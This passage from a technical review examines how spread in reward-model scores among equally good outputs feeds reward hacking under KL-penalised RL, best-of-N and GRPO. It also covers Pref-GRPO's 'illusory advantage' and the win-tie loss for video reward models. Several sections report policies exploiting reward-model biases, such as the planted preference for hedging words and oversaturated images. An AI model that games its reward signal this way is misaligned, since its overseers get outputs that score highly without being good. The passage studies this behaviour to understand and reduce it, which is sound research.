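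The Ties score varied with both the training data and the training settings. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with the two combined. For a model built on Tulu 3 8B, going from one to three passes through the data raised the score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a moderate learning rate, but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a high one. Longer training therefore doesn't always lower the score, though one might expect it to because the loss keeps pushing margins wider. Some of these changes may come from ranking accuracy rather than margins, since the Ties score combines both.

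A developer who looks only at the benchmark's total score could easily miss the problem. Malik and colleagues take an unweighted average of six subsets, so Ties counts for one sixth of the total. Viswanathan and colleagues put its share at one sixteenth, which doesn't match an unweighted average. The margin part is worth about one fifteenth of the total, so a reward model that failed it on every prompt would lose fewer than 7 points out of 100.

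Some researchers don't measure the margins. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties subset because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting, and *VERA* (2026) tests which answers a judge selects, so its Ties results can't be compared with the published ones.

The RewardBench 2 total also predicts performance in best-of-N selection, where spread among the scores of good answers does little harm. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the total. The correlation was lower for Ties, which they attribute to skills that the other benchmarks don't test. Best-of-N selection would also hide oversensitivity, because picking any of several correct answers earns full marks.

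### Random spread and learnable spread

Specificity measures how often the scores of equally good outputs differ, but not whether the differences follow a pattern, which matters a great deal in reinforcement learning. If a reward model favours golden light on some prompts and grey skies on others, with no regularity, the pushes on the policy largely cancel out, but they add up if it favours golden light on every prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, pushes of size 1 in random directions typically leave a total of about 100, whereas pushes of only 0.1 in the same direction add up to 1,000.

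Viswanathan and colleagues treat the error η as random in their proofs, but point out that it is really a function of the prompt and the answer, so a policy can learn which features raise it. To show this, they built reward models with a known bias towards hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

Most of the training pairs for these reward models set a correct answer against an incorrect one in the same style. The remaining 10% or 20% set a hedged answer against an equally correct confident one, and taught the reward model to prefer the hedged answer. With 20% of such pairs, a policy trained on the reward model's scores at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more and more. By step 112, its answer to a riddle used "possibly" in sentence after sentence. With 10%, performance still declined, but the hedging was not as obviously excessive.

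The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a consistent preference between equally good answers, even when most of the training data reward correctness. Because the researchers planted that preference, the experiment doesn't show how much of the spread in ordinary reward models' scores is learnable.

Another of their results suggests that the spread isn't just instability in the network. They scored each answer four times, each time with a random 2% of the network switched off, and averaged the results. If instability caused the differences in score between equally good answers, averaging should have brought the scores closer together. Instead, specificity stayed within about one percentage point for three of the reward models and fell from 41.4% to 32.0% for GRM. This is weak evidence because the four versions share nearly all their weights, so they would share most of their biases.

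A more direct test compares outputs for the same prompt with and without a given feature, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins in ChatGPT's answers to a reward signal. If the feature raises scores on most prompts without improving quality, a policy can learn to exploit it. Developers must first suspect the right feature, though, which was easier for OpenAI because the word "goblin" was easy for users to notice.

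## How a few high scores come to dominate optimisation

Score differences among equally good outputs do harm only if optimisation acts on them, and how strongly it acts depends on the method. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty magnifies score gaps exponentially, best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and GRPO rescales the gaps within each group.

The same small example applies to all three. Suppose a policy answers a prompt with eight different outputs, each equally often. Four fail, and the reward model scores them 0. The other four pass and are equally good, but the reward model gives three of them 3 points and the last one 9.

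### Exponential reweighting under a KL penalty

The policy's objective is its average reward minus the KL penalty. Write β for the strength of that penalty (λ in the earlier formula). The best policy has an exact formula. It multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential of its score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and substitute it into the objective. The scores cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so π* is the best the policy can do.

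For two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on reward hacking in image generators, derive the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If both outputs start out equally likely, a 6-point excess makes one of them e⁶ ≈ 403 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely at β = 3. The table shows what happens to the eight outputs, and what would happen if the four passes shared the same average score equally:

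| Scores of the passes | β | Highest-scoring pass | Each other pass | Each fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 9 | 1 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 3, 3, 3, 9 | 3 | 62.3% | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| 4.5 each | 1 | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| 4.5 each | 3 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 4.6% |

The uneven scores produce slightly fewer fails, because the top-scoring output takes probability from everything else. But they immediately reduce variety, since at β = 1 the policy has almost stopped producing three good outputs. Quality can suffer later if whatever earned the extra 6 points becomes harmful when the policy exaggerates it, as the hedging words did in the experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues.

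Even a rare output can become common if it scores far above the rest. If the starting model produces an output once in a thousand tries and it scores 6 points above all the others, its share rises to 29% at β = 1, but only to 0.7% at β = 3. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so the scale of the scores matters under this objective.

Outputs with equal scores keep the relative proportions they had in the starting model. This preserves variety among good outputs, but He et al. consider it a weakness because a good output that the starting model rarely produces will stay rare.

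Training only approaches the optimum given by this formula. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that sampling from it exactly would require a sum over every possible continuation of a text. A run that stops early will therefore show less concentration than the table does.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

If 6 extra points can have this much effect, far larger errors might make the KL penalty completely ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether this can happen depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. As a value increases, the chance of exceeding it falls more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed distribution, and at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed one, such as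 the normal distribution.

Their proof rests on a simple trade. Suppose the policy shifts just enough probability to outputs scoring above some high threshold $t$ that they make up a share $c/t$ of everything it produces. Those outputs add about $c$ points or more to the average reward, however high the threshold. If the starting model produces them with probability $q$, the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q}.$$

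With $c = 10$ and a threshold of 1,000, 1% of outputs come from the extreme tail. If the tail is heavy, with $q = 1/t^2$, the policy gains at least 10 points at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the threshold to 100,000 lowers the divergence to about 0.001. If the tail is exponential, with $q = e^{-t}$, the divergence is close to 10 at both thresholds.

With a heavy tail, a policy can earn a very high average reward while behaving almost exactly like the starting model and producing no better outputs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By contrast, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's quality rise without limit.

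Both results have limits in practice. The first shows that bad policies with high rewards exist, but training might not find them. The second assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely.

They then measured the scores of two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. An automated search for high-scoring sequences found little to exploit. A policy that used the best sequence found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain roughly 0.02 points.

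Limited later evidence is consistent with this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to exploit a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has.

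*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) measured scores for single-token answers to a question about the "greatest thing". In every reward model tested, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. These scores are skewed, but a skewed distribution can still have a light tail. A good reward model should also give only a few high scores here, because most tokens are poor answers to such a question.

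Over-focus can occur even when the scores have light tails. In the table above, the largest score is only 9, yet one output gets 99% of the probability. The KL penalty fails completely only when the tails are heavy, but a score gap of a few times β is enough to concentrate the policy on one of several equally good outputs.

### Why the winner in best-of-N is usually overrated

Because best-of-N uses only the ranking, cutting the favourite's score from 9 to 3.01 would change nothing.

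Among equally good outputs, the one with the most favourable error scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 4 equally good outputs is overrated by 1.03 points on average, the highest of 16 by 1.77 and the highest of 64 by about 2.3.

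The output with the highest score can be overrated and still be a good choice. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. Half of the top output's lead over the average score is then error and half is real quality, so choosing from a larger sample still gives better outputs.

Optimisation can favour bad outputs when their scores vary more than those of good outputs. Suppose half of a policy's outputs are good and half are bad, with normally distributed scores in each group. Good outputs average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks 81% of good-bad pairs correctly. But about 1 in 260 outputs scores above 5, and 82% of those are bad, so picking the highest-scoring of several hundred outputs would usually return a bad one.

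Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula for the average quality of the winner:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Here $u$ is an output's score rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $Q(u)$ is the average true quality at that rank. As $N$ grows, the weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest ranks. At $N = 64$, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of outputs. A flaw confined to that 1% could spoil the selection while hardly affecting pairwise accuracy.

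They also analyse how the quality of the top-scoring output changes as $N$ grows, assuming that quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen output, because an extreme score then indicates an extreme error and carries almost no information about quality.

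*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows how large the decline can be. A chatbot with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers per question, and a reward model chose one. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. On the reasoning benchmark BBH-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

They suspected that the winning answers were unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. To test this, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor. Accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 rose to 81.1%, which supports the idea that inflated scores for unusual answers caused the decline. However, choosing the most predictable answer and ignoring the reward model's score gave 80.3%, so the reward model's score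 added little.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With Starling-7B, the chosen program at N = 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random one. Even with a 340-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

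The two papers used different reward models and chatbots, and 512 answers reach much more extreme scores than 32 do. But in a separate test with up to 256 answers per problem, Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K with any of four reward models, so the number of answers can't be the whole explanation. The combination of reward model, policy and task seems to matter most.

The size of the gaps between scores matters again in soft best-of-N, which picks one of the sampled outputs at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature. For the eight outputs in the example, a temperature of 3 gives the top output the same 62.3% chance as a KL penalty with β = 3. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compares this with weights proportional to the score, which result from replacing the KL penalty with one that penalises large increases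 in probability more heavily. Proportional weights would give the top output a 50% chance and each other passing output 17%.

Their own method chooses between the two kinds of weighting for each prompt. It moves towards proportional weights when many outputs score close to the maximum, a pattern they call a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues use the same term for rare, extreme scores, so findings about heavy tails in one paper don't apply to the other.

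### Three groups of eight in GRPO

For the eight outputs in the example, the mean score is 2.25 and the standard deviation 2.90, so GRPO gives the top output a group advantage of 6.75/2.90 = 2.32. Two other groups make useful comparisons:

| Scores in the group | Highest-scoring pass | Each other pass | Each fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at 0, 0, 0, 0; passes at 3, 3, 3, 9 | 2.32 | 0.26 | −0.77 |
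| Fails at 0, 0, 0, 0; passes at 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| No fails; seven passes at 4.00, one at 4.01 | 2.65 | −0.38 | – |

When the four passes have equal scores, each supplies a quarter of the group's positive weight. With scores of 3, 3, 3 and 9, the top output supplies three quarters of the weight, and the policy learns nine times as much from it as from any other pass. This is a simple case of over-focus. Lian and colleagues measured a milder one in the advantages from video training.

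If the top output scored 15 instead of 9, the group's mean would rise to 3 and the other passing outputs would have an advantage of zero. If it scored 27, their advantage would be −0.17, so training would make them less likely even though they are as good as the top output.

In a group of $G$ outputs, the top output's advantage can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. It reaches this limit when all the other outputs have the same score, whether it leads them by 0.01 or by a million.

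The reason is that the standard deviation is, by definition, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing by it makes the average squared advantage exactly 1 in every group whose scores are not all equal:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{(r_i-\bar r)^2}{\operatorname{std}(r)^2} = 1.$$

Every such group therefore carries the same total weight, and the scores only determine how it is divided among the outputs. Dividing all the scores by ten would be equivalent to making the penalty ten times stronger under the plain KL objective, but in standard GRPO it changes neither the advantages nor their balance with the KL penalty. A remedy for over-focus in GRPO has to change the relative spacing of the scores.

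### Stretching the scores without changing their order

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much spacing can matter. They trained a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters by GRPO with a KL penalty, using a small reward model for the scores and a stronger one as the gold reward. In some runs they raised the size of each score to the power κ and kept its sign:

$$\tilde r = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa \in \{1, 6, 8, 10\}.$$

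This doesn't change the order of the outputs, so the reward model's accuracy stays the same, but it greatly stretches the top of the scale. At κ = 8, a score of 1.5 becomes 26 and a score of 2 becomes 256.

Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, four fail and score 0, three pass and score 1.5, and one passes and scores 2. The top output's advantage is 1.44, and the other three passing outputs each get 0.83. Stretching with κ = 8 raises the top output's advantage to 2.62 and lowers that of the other three passing outputs to −0.20, so training now discourages them.

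With the original scores, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear separation between the training reward and the gold reward. With the stretched scores, the training reward generally kept climbing as the policy moved away from its starting model, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. A different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, more strongly discourages large increases in an output's probability. With this penalty, the gold reward usually rose and then levelled off.

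The order of the scores was the same in every run, so a difference in ranking can't explain the collapse. This is the most direct evidence that the distribution of scores matters apart from their ranking. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary reward models spread their scores widely enough to cause a collapse, since the powers of 6 to 10 were a stress test. Stretching the scores also widened the gaps between good and bad outputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spread among equally good ones.

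### Illusory advantage

The group with seven scores of 4.00 and one of 4.01 shows a different problem. The difference of 0.01 points is negligible, yet GRPO gives the top output the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

Groups in which every output passes become more common as training succeeds. With groups of eight, all eight outputs pass in 0.4% of groups when the policy's pass rate is 50%, in 43% when it is 90%, and in 92% when it is 99%. More and more of the training signal then comes from differences among passes.

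If those differences follow a pattern, the policy can learn it. In the golden-light example, good videos score 3.28 with golden light and 2 without. In a group with four of each, the videos with golden light get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, the same as if the others had failed. Reducing the bonus for golden light from 1.28 points to 0.0128 wouldn't change these advantages.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) calls this effect "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking in image generation to it. The paper shows that the size of the training update includes a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, so GRPO magnifies each difference more when the scores are closer together.

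When the image generator FLUX.1-dev was trained on groups of eight images with the reward model HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With a second reward model, UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores, which fits the explanation, but this is weak evidence because the two reward models differ in many other ways. All four automatic image-quality scores were higher after training with HPSv2 than before, despite the visible damage, so the finding rests mainly on looking at the images.

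Wang and colleagues' remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats. In the full method, a separate model compares the images in pairs. To test whether win rates help on their own, they also computed them from UnifiedReward's ordinary scores. This noticeably reduced the drift towards dark images, although the reward model was the same. But most of the gain on their benchmark of how well images match their prompts came from the pairwise model. Win rates from UnifiedReward's scores raised the result only from 63.6 to 64.3, while the full method reached 69.5.

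Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the larger variance of win rates, but GRPO's normalisation removes that variance. A more likely reason is that win rates change the spacing between scores. If eight images have eight different scores, their win rates are evenly spaced and the top image's advantage is always 1.53, however far its score was ahead of the rest. In the group with passes at 3, 3, 3 and 9, win rates lower the top output's advantage from 2.32 to 1.82 and raise the other passes' advantage from 0.26 to 0.64.

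Win rates don't help when scores are nearly equal. The output scoring 4.01 beats all seven others, which beat none, so its advantage is still 2.65. If the other seven also differed slightly, win rates would turn those differences into a full ranking. Removing illusory advantage would require a comparison that can treat nearly equal scores as a tie.

The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes several other changes to the normalisation. VGPO addresses the opposite worry, that groups with similar scores teach the model too little, by adding a term based on the absolute level of the reward. When a developer combines several rewards, such as one for appearance and one for matching the prompt, Multi-GRPO normalises each separately. This stops a reward with large values from dominating the others, but it also means that, before any weighting, a reward that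 barely distinguishes the outputs has as much influence as one that separates them clearly.

The simplest change is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. The illusory advantage of the output with 4.01 points would then shrink to less than 0.01. But the output with 9 points would have an advantage of 6.75, still nine times the 0.75 that each of the other passes would have. The overall size of the scores would also matter again. The average squared advantage would be 8.4 in the group with the 9-point output and 4 in the group where all the passes score 4, so groups with an outlier would influence training more than they do now.

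## The win-tie loss: training good outputs towards equal scores

Lian and colleagues change how the reward model is trained, whereas changing GRPO's normalisation leaves the reward model's scores as they are. They add training pairs made of two passing videos and penalise any difference between the two scores. In their abstract for CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, they say they want to reduce "over-focus on a small number of top-scoring samples".

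### Building ties from pass/fail labels

Annotators marked each of 250,000 videos as pass or fail on three dimensions. Subject deformity covers distorted faces and limbs, and subjects that melt, flicker or change identity from frame to frame. Physical plausibility covers movement, collisions, and the behaviour of materials such as water and cloth. Semantic alignment is how well the video matches its prompt. The experiments that compare losses use a reward model for the first two dimensions.

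Because each video was labelled pass or fail on its own, Lian and colleagues could pair videos from different prompts, such as a passing video of a dancer with a failing video of a waterfall. They could also use prompts that produced only one video. From the labelled videos they drew 350,000 win-lose pairs, each with one pass and one fail, and 150,000 win-tie pairs, each with two passes.

The team inferred the tie in a win-tie pair from the two videos' separate pass labels, not from an annotator's judgement that they were equal. They did not infer ties between failing videos, since one might have a slightly bent finger and another a melted face.

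### Half a win and half a loss

For a win-lose pair, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. For a win-tie pair, Lian and colleagues count half a win for each video. Writing Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The two halves combine into one simple function. Multiplying the sigmoids gives

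$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = \frac{1}{(1+e^{-\Delta})(1+e^{\Delta})} = \frac{1}{\left(e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}\right)^2}.$$

The sum in the last bracket is 2 cosh(Δ/2), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. Taking minus half the logarithm leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = \log\!\big(2\cosh(\Delta/2)\big), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}}{d\Delta} = \tfrac12\tanh(\Delta/2).$$

The loss is lowest when the scores are equal, and even then it is log 2, or 0.69, because the reward model is predicting a coin toss. The slope is the strength with which training pulls the two scores together. The table compares it with the push that drives a pass and a fail apart when they have the same gap:

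| Gap between the scores | Pull on two tied passes | Push on a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The two forces always add up to 0.5. As training moves passes away from fails, the push between them weakens, but the pull between two passes with unequal scores stays just as strong.

This is the main difference from the plain loss, which also evens out the scores of passes that are paired with the same fails, but more and more slowly. Suppose a fail scores 0 and two passes score 5 and 7. The plain loss pushes the lower pass up with a strength of 0.0067 and the higher one with a strength of 0.0009, so the gap barely changes. A win-tie pair pulls the two passes together with a strength of 0.38.

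When the gap Δ is small, the loss on a tie is approximately log 2 + Δ²/8. Averaged over randomly drawn pairs of passes, this equals log 2 plus a quarter of the variance of the passes' scores, so for small gaps the win-tie pairs directly penalise within-class spread.

When the gap is large, the loss grows almost linearly and the pull never exceeds 0.5. At a gap of 6 points the pull is 0.498, whereas a purely quadratic penalty with the same curvature at zero would give 1.5. Because of this cap, an extreme outlier is pulled back hardly more strongly than a pass that leads by 4 points, but the cap also limits the damage from a pair that the team wrongly treated as a tie.

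### Pseudo-games

Statisticians have long used a similar trick to keep scores finite, which we met earlier as the small number ε that Yan adds to both sides' win counts. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, works out what such invented results do to the scores. If every pair of competitors receives δ extra wins in each direction, the fit gains a penalty of

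$$-\delta\,\log\{p(1-p)\},$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that one competitor beats the other. With δ = ½ this is exactly the loss on a tie. A win-tie pair is therefore a pseudo-game in which each side wins half.

Glickman suggests judging the penalty's strength by considering two players about whom we know only that one beat the other in their single game. The estimated chance that the winner would win again is 100% without pseudo-games and (1 + δ)/(1 + 2δ) with them, which is 75% when δ = ½.

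Pseudo-games shrink real differences along with accidental ones, but this can improve predictions. Glickman applied them to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, choosing δ by how well the scores predicted games left out of the fit. The best value, about 1.26, reduced the gap between the top-rated Milwaukee Brewers and the bottom-rated Colorado Rockies from 1.37 to 0.91, which lowered Milwaukee's predicted chance of beating Colorado from 80% to 71%. Colorado really was the weaker team, but the smaller gap gave the better forecast because a single season exaggerates extremes.

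Pseudo-games between every pair also stop the best team's lead from growing without limit. But win-tie pairs add half-wins only among the passes, so no pass ever loses to a fail, and Ford's condition for finite scores is still not met. The score gap between good and bad videos can keep growing while the good videos' scores move closer together.

### The golden-light example with ties

In the earlier example with invented numbers, golden light made a video neither better nor worse, but appeared in 50% of passes and 10% of fails. Quality was worth 2 points, and the plain loss gave golden light a weight of 1.28 points. Now let 30% of the training pairs be ties between random passes, the same share that Lian and colleagues used. Golden light appears on only one side in half of these ties, and each such tie pulls the weight $w$ towards zero. The forces balance when

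$$0.7\,\big[0.45\,\sigma(-2-w) - 0.05\,\sigma(-2+w)\big] = 0.3\times 0.5\times\tfrac12\tanh(w/2),$$

which gives $w$ ≈ 0.49. A pass with golden light now scores 2.49 instead of 3.28, and a pass without it still scores 2. Every pass still outscores every fail, so accuracy remains at 100% and gives no sign that anything has improved.

The result depends on the share of ties and on how well the reward model already separates passes from fails:

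| Share of ties | Weight of golden light, quality worth 2 points | Weight of golden light, quality worth 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.05 |

With ties, the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the reward model gets better at recognising quality, which hardly happened with the plain loss. Once the reward model confidently separates passes from fails, the win-lose pairs do little to reinforce the shortcut, while the ties still penalise it. Even a modest share of ties could therefore have a large effect in a reward model that is already accurate, at least if the shortcut is as simple as this one.

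The change also helps in GRPO when a group contains both passes and fails. In a group with four fails and three passes without golden light, and one pass with it, the pass with golden light gets 2.5 times the group advantage of each other pass under the plain loss. With 30% ties, it gets 1.5 times.

However, if every output in the group passes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the improvement, as it would cancel any reduction in the golden-light bonus. In real groups, scores also vary randomly, so ties would help only if they shrank the learnable differences more than the random ones.

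### Flaws that ties don't reach

Win-tie pairs act only on features that differ between passes. Suppose every pass and 10% of the fails in the training data had golden light. Golden light would then cancel out in every win-tie pair, while 90% of the win-lose pairs would push its weight up and none would push it down. Its best-fitting weight would be infinite with or without ties. The passes would all receive the same bonus, so none would stand out, but the policy could still raise the score of a bad video by adding golden light.

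Slow movement might be a real feature of this kind. If fast movement often produces deformed limbs, most videos that pass will be slow, and a reward model could learn to reward slowness itself. This could lead to nearly still videos like those Su and colleagues obtained by optimising a plain reward model, although they didn't trace the stillness to such a feature.

Ties also shrink differences that people care about. If the feature were especially graceful movement instead of golden light, and it appeared in the same 50% of passes and 10% of fails, its weight would also fall from 1.28 to 0.49. There is no way to tell the two cases apart from the pass/fail labels.

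A third gap is that the policy, as it trains, may start producing an artefact that appears in no labelled video. No tie would then pair a pass that has the artefact with one that doesn't, so the ties could limit the artefact's weight only indirectly, through features it shares with familiar videos. Lian and colleagues expect the ties to flatten "spurious spikes" in the scores, but this is certain only where the training data include passes on and around the spike. To cover new artefacts, developers would need to label videos from the partly trained generator.

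### When two passes count as equal

Lian and colleagues recognise that a pass is an absolute state on some dimensions, while on others it means only that the video cleared a subjective bar. They propose checking, for each dimension, whether two videos that both pass have identical quality or differ negligibly. If so, developers can build ties from the shared pass label, but they shouldn't if one passing video may still be better than another.

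The principle is sensible, but answering the question takes judgement. Subject deformity looks like a good candidate because a video with no deformity can't be improved in that respect. However, annotators are asked to penalise severe distortions, so a video with a slightly odd hand might pass alongside a flawless one. Whether that difference is negligible depends on what the developers want from the generator.

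Disagreement between annotators adds to the difficulty, as they agreed on 77% of single-video labels. If about half of all labels are passes, a second annotator would fail roughly 23% of the passing videos. Around 40% of win-tie pairs would then contain at least one such video. Many of these videos are probably borderline and really are worse than their partners.

Developers could check whether ties are justified on a dimension by asking people to compare pairs of videos that both pass. A tie is justified if neither video wins much more than half the time. Lian and colleagues had annotators compare videos in pairs, but only to measure their consistency, and they don't report results for pairs of passes.

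### Training HunyuanVideo

To see whether the ties improve a real generator, Lian and colleagues built reward models on InternVL3, an open vision-language model. They also designed a new way to compute the score, called Hierarchical Progressive Query Attention. A learned query collects information from one layer of the network, and the result becomes the query for a later layer. This repeats through several layers. The model then adds a separate summary of the final layer and turns the total into a score. The design is meant to combine fine visual detail with the overall meaning of the scene.

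They then trained HunyuanVideo, Tencent's 14-billion-parameter video generator, against each reward model for at most 500 steps. Training used DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video generators, with eight videos in each group. They judged the results with two automatic measures. Human fidelity, from the benchmark VBench-2.0, measures how well people in the videos keep a normal body, the same clothes and the same face. Motion quality is a score from VideoAlign, an existing reward model for video.

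| Reward model used in training | Reward-model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.8426 | −0.0980 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | – | 0.8695 | 0.1607 |
| Plain loss | 77.63% | 0.8693 | 0.1719 |
| Win-tie loss | 78.27% | 0.8999 | 0.3302 |

The two losses produce reward models with almost equal accuracy, differing by 0.64 percentage points, or by 0.85 if we use the 78.48% that the paper gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same win-tie model. But the generator trained with the win-tie reward model gained 0.057 in human fidelity over the original, more than twice the 0.027 gained with the plain one. We would expect this if the ties changed the spacing of the scores more than their order.

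Lian and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no error bars, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they trained the same generator again. They show frames from the videos side by side but give no human ratings of them.

The win-tie model also had 43% more training data than the plain reward model, 500,000 pairs compared with 350,000. Both models made three passes through their data. A plain model trained on 500,000 win-lose pairs would have been a fairer baseline.

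### Where the gain in human fidelity comes from

*VBench-2.0* (2025) calculates human fidelity as the average of three sub-scores, for anatomy, clothes and identity. Three models trained on 150,000 real and generated frames detect deformed hands, faces and bodies. A vision-language model answers questions about whether the outfit stays the same, and a face-recognition network compares the person's face across frames.

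Lian and colleagues report these sub-scores for two kinds of reward model, one using their new architecture and the other using the probability of a "yes" answer as its score.

| Reward model | Anatomy | Clothes | Identity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.8915 | 0.8905 | 0.7457 | 0.8426 |
| New architecture, plain loss | 0.9153 | 0.9064 | 0.7861 | 0.8693 |
| New architecture, win-tie loss | 0.9164 | 0.9231 | 0.8601 | 0.8999 |
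| "Yes" probability, plain loss | 0.9154 | 0.9067 | 0.7778 | 0.8666 |
| "Yes" probability, win-tie loss | 0.9312 | 0.9259 | 0.8013 | 0.8861 |

With the new architecture, about four fifths of the win-tie loss's advantage over the plain loss comes from identity. Anatomy, the closest match to the deformed limbs annotators were looking for, improved by only 0.0011. The identity gain is still relevant because the guidelines for subject deformity also cover people who change from frame to frame.

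A less welcome explanation is that the people in the videos moved less, since faces and clothes are easier to keep consistent when they hardly move. The paper's tables include no measure of motion in the trained generator's videos, such as the dynamic degree used by Su and colleagues, so we can't rule this out.

The "yes" architecture gives the best support for the win-tie loss because it is a second test. Overall fidelity rose from 0.8666 to 0.8861, and the gain was spread fairly evenly over anatomy, clothes and identity. All three sub-scores improved with both architectures, which would be less likely if the gains were pure noise, though the sub-scores from one generator aren't independent of each other.

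The benchmark has only about 70 prompts per dimension. If each prompt gave a single pass or fail for clothes, a score of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.036. That is twice the difference that the win-tie loss made to the clothes sub-score with the new architecture. Generating several videos per prompt would reduce the error.

Published scores for the original HunyuanVideo also give a rough idea of how much the measure can vary. Its sub-scores average 0.824 in *VBench-2.0* and 0.843 in the results of Lian and colleagues. For clothes alone, the scores are 0.830 and 0.891. The two teams generated videos at different resolutions, so these gaps don't measure the variation between identical runs. But the overall gap of 0.019 is about as large as the gain from the win-tie loss with the "yes" architecture, and about three fifths of the gain with the new one.

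### The motion-quality result

Motion quality rose even more clearly, from 0.1719 with the plain loss to 0.3302 with the win-tie loss. But this measure is the output of a reward model, so it may share flaws with the one used in training. If both models gave higher scores to smooth, slow movement, for example, optimising for one score would raise the other without making the videos better.

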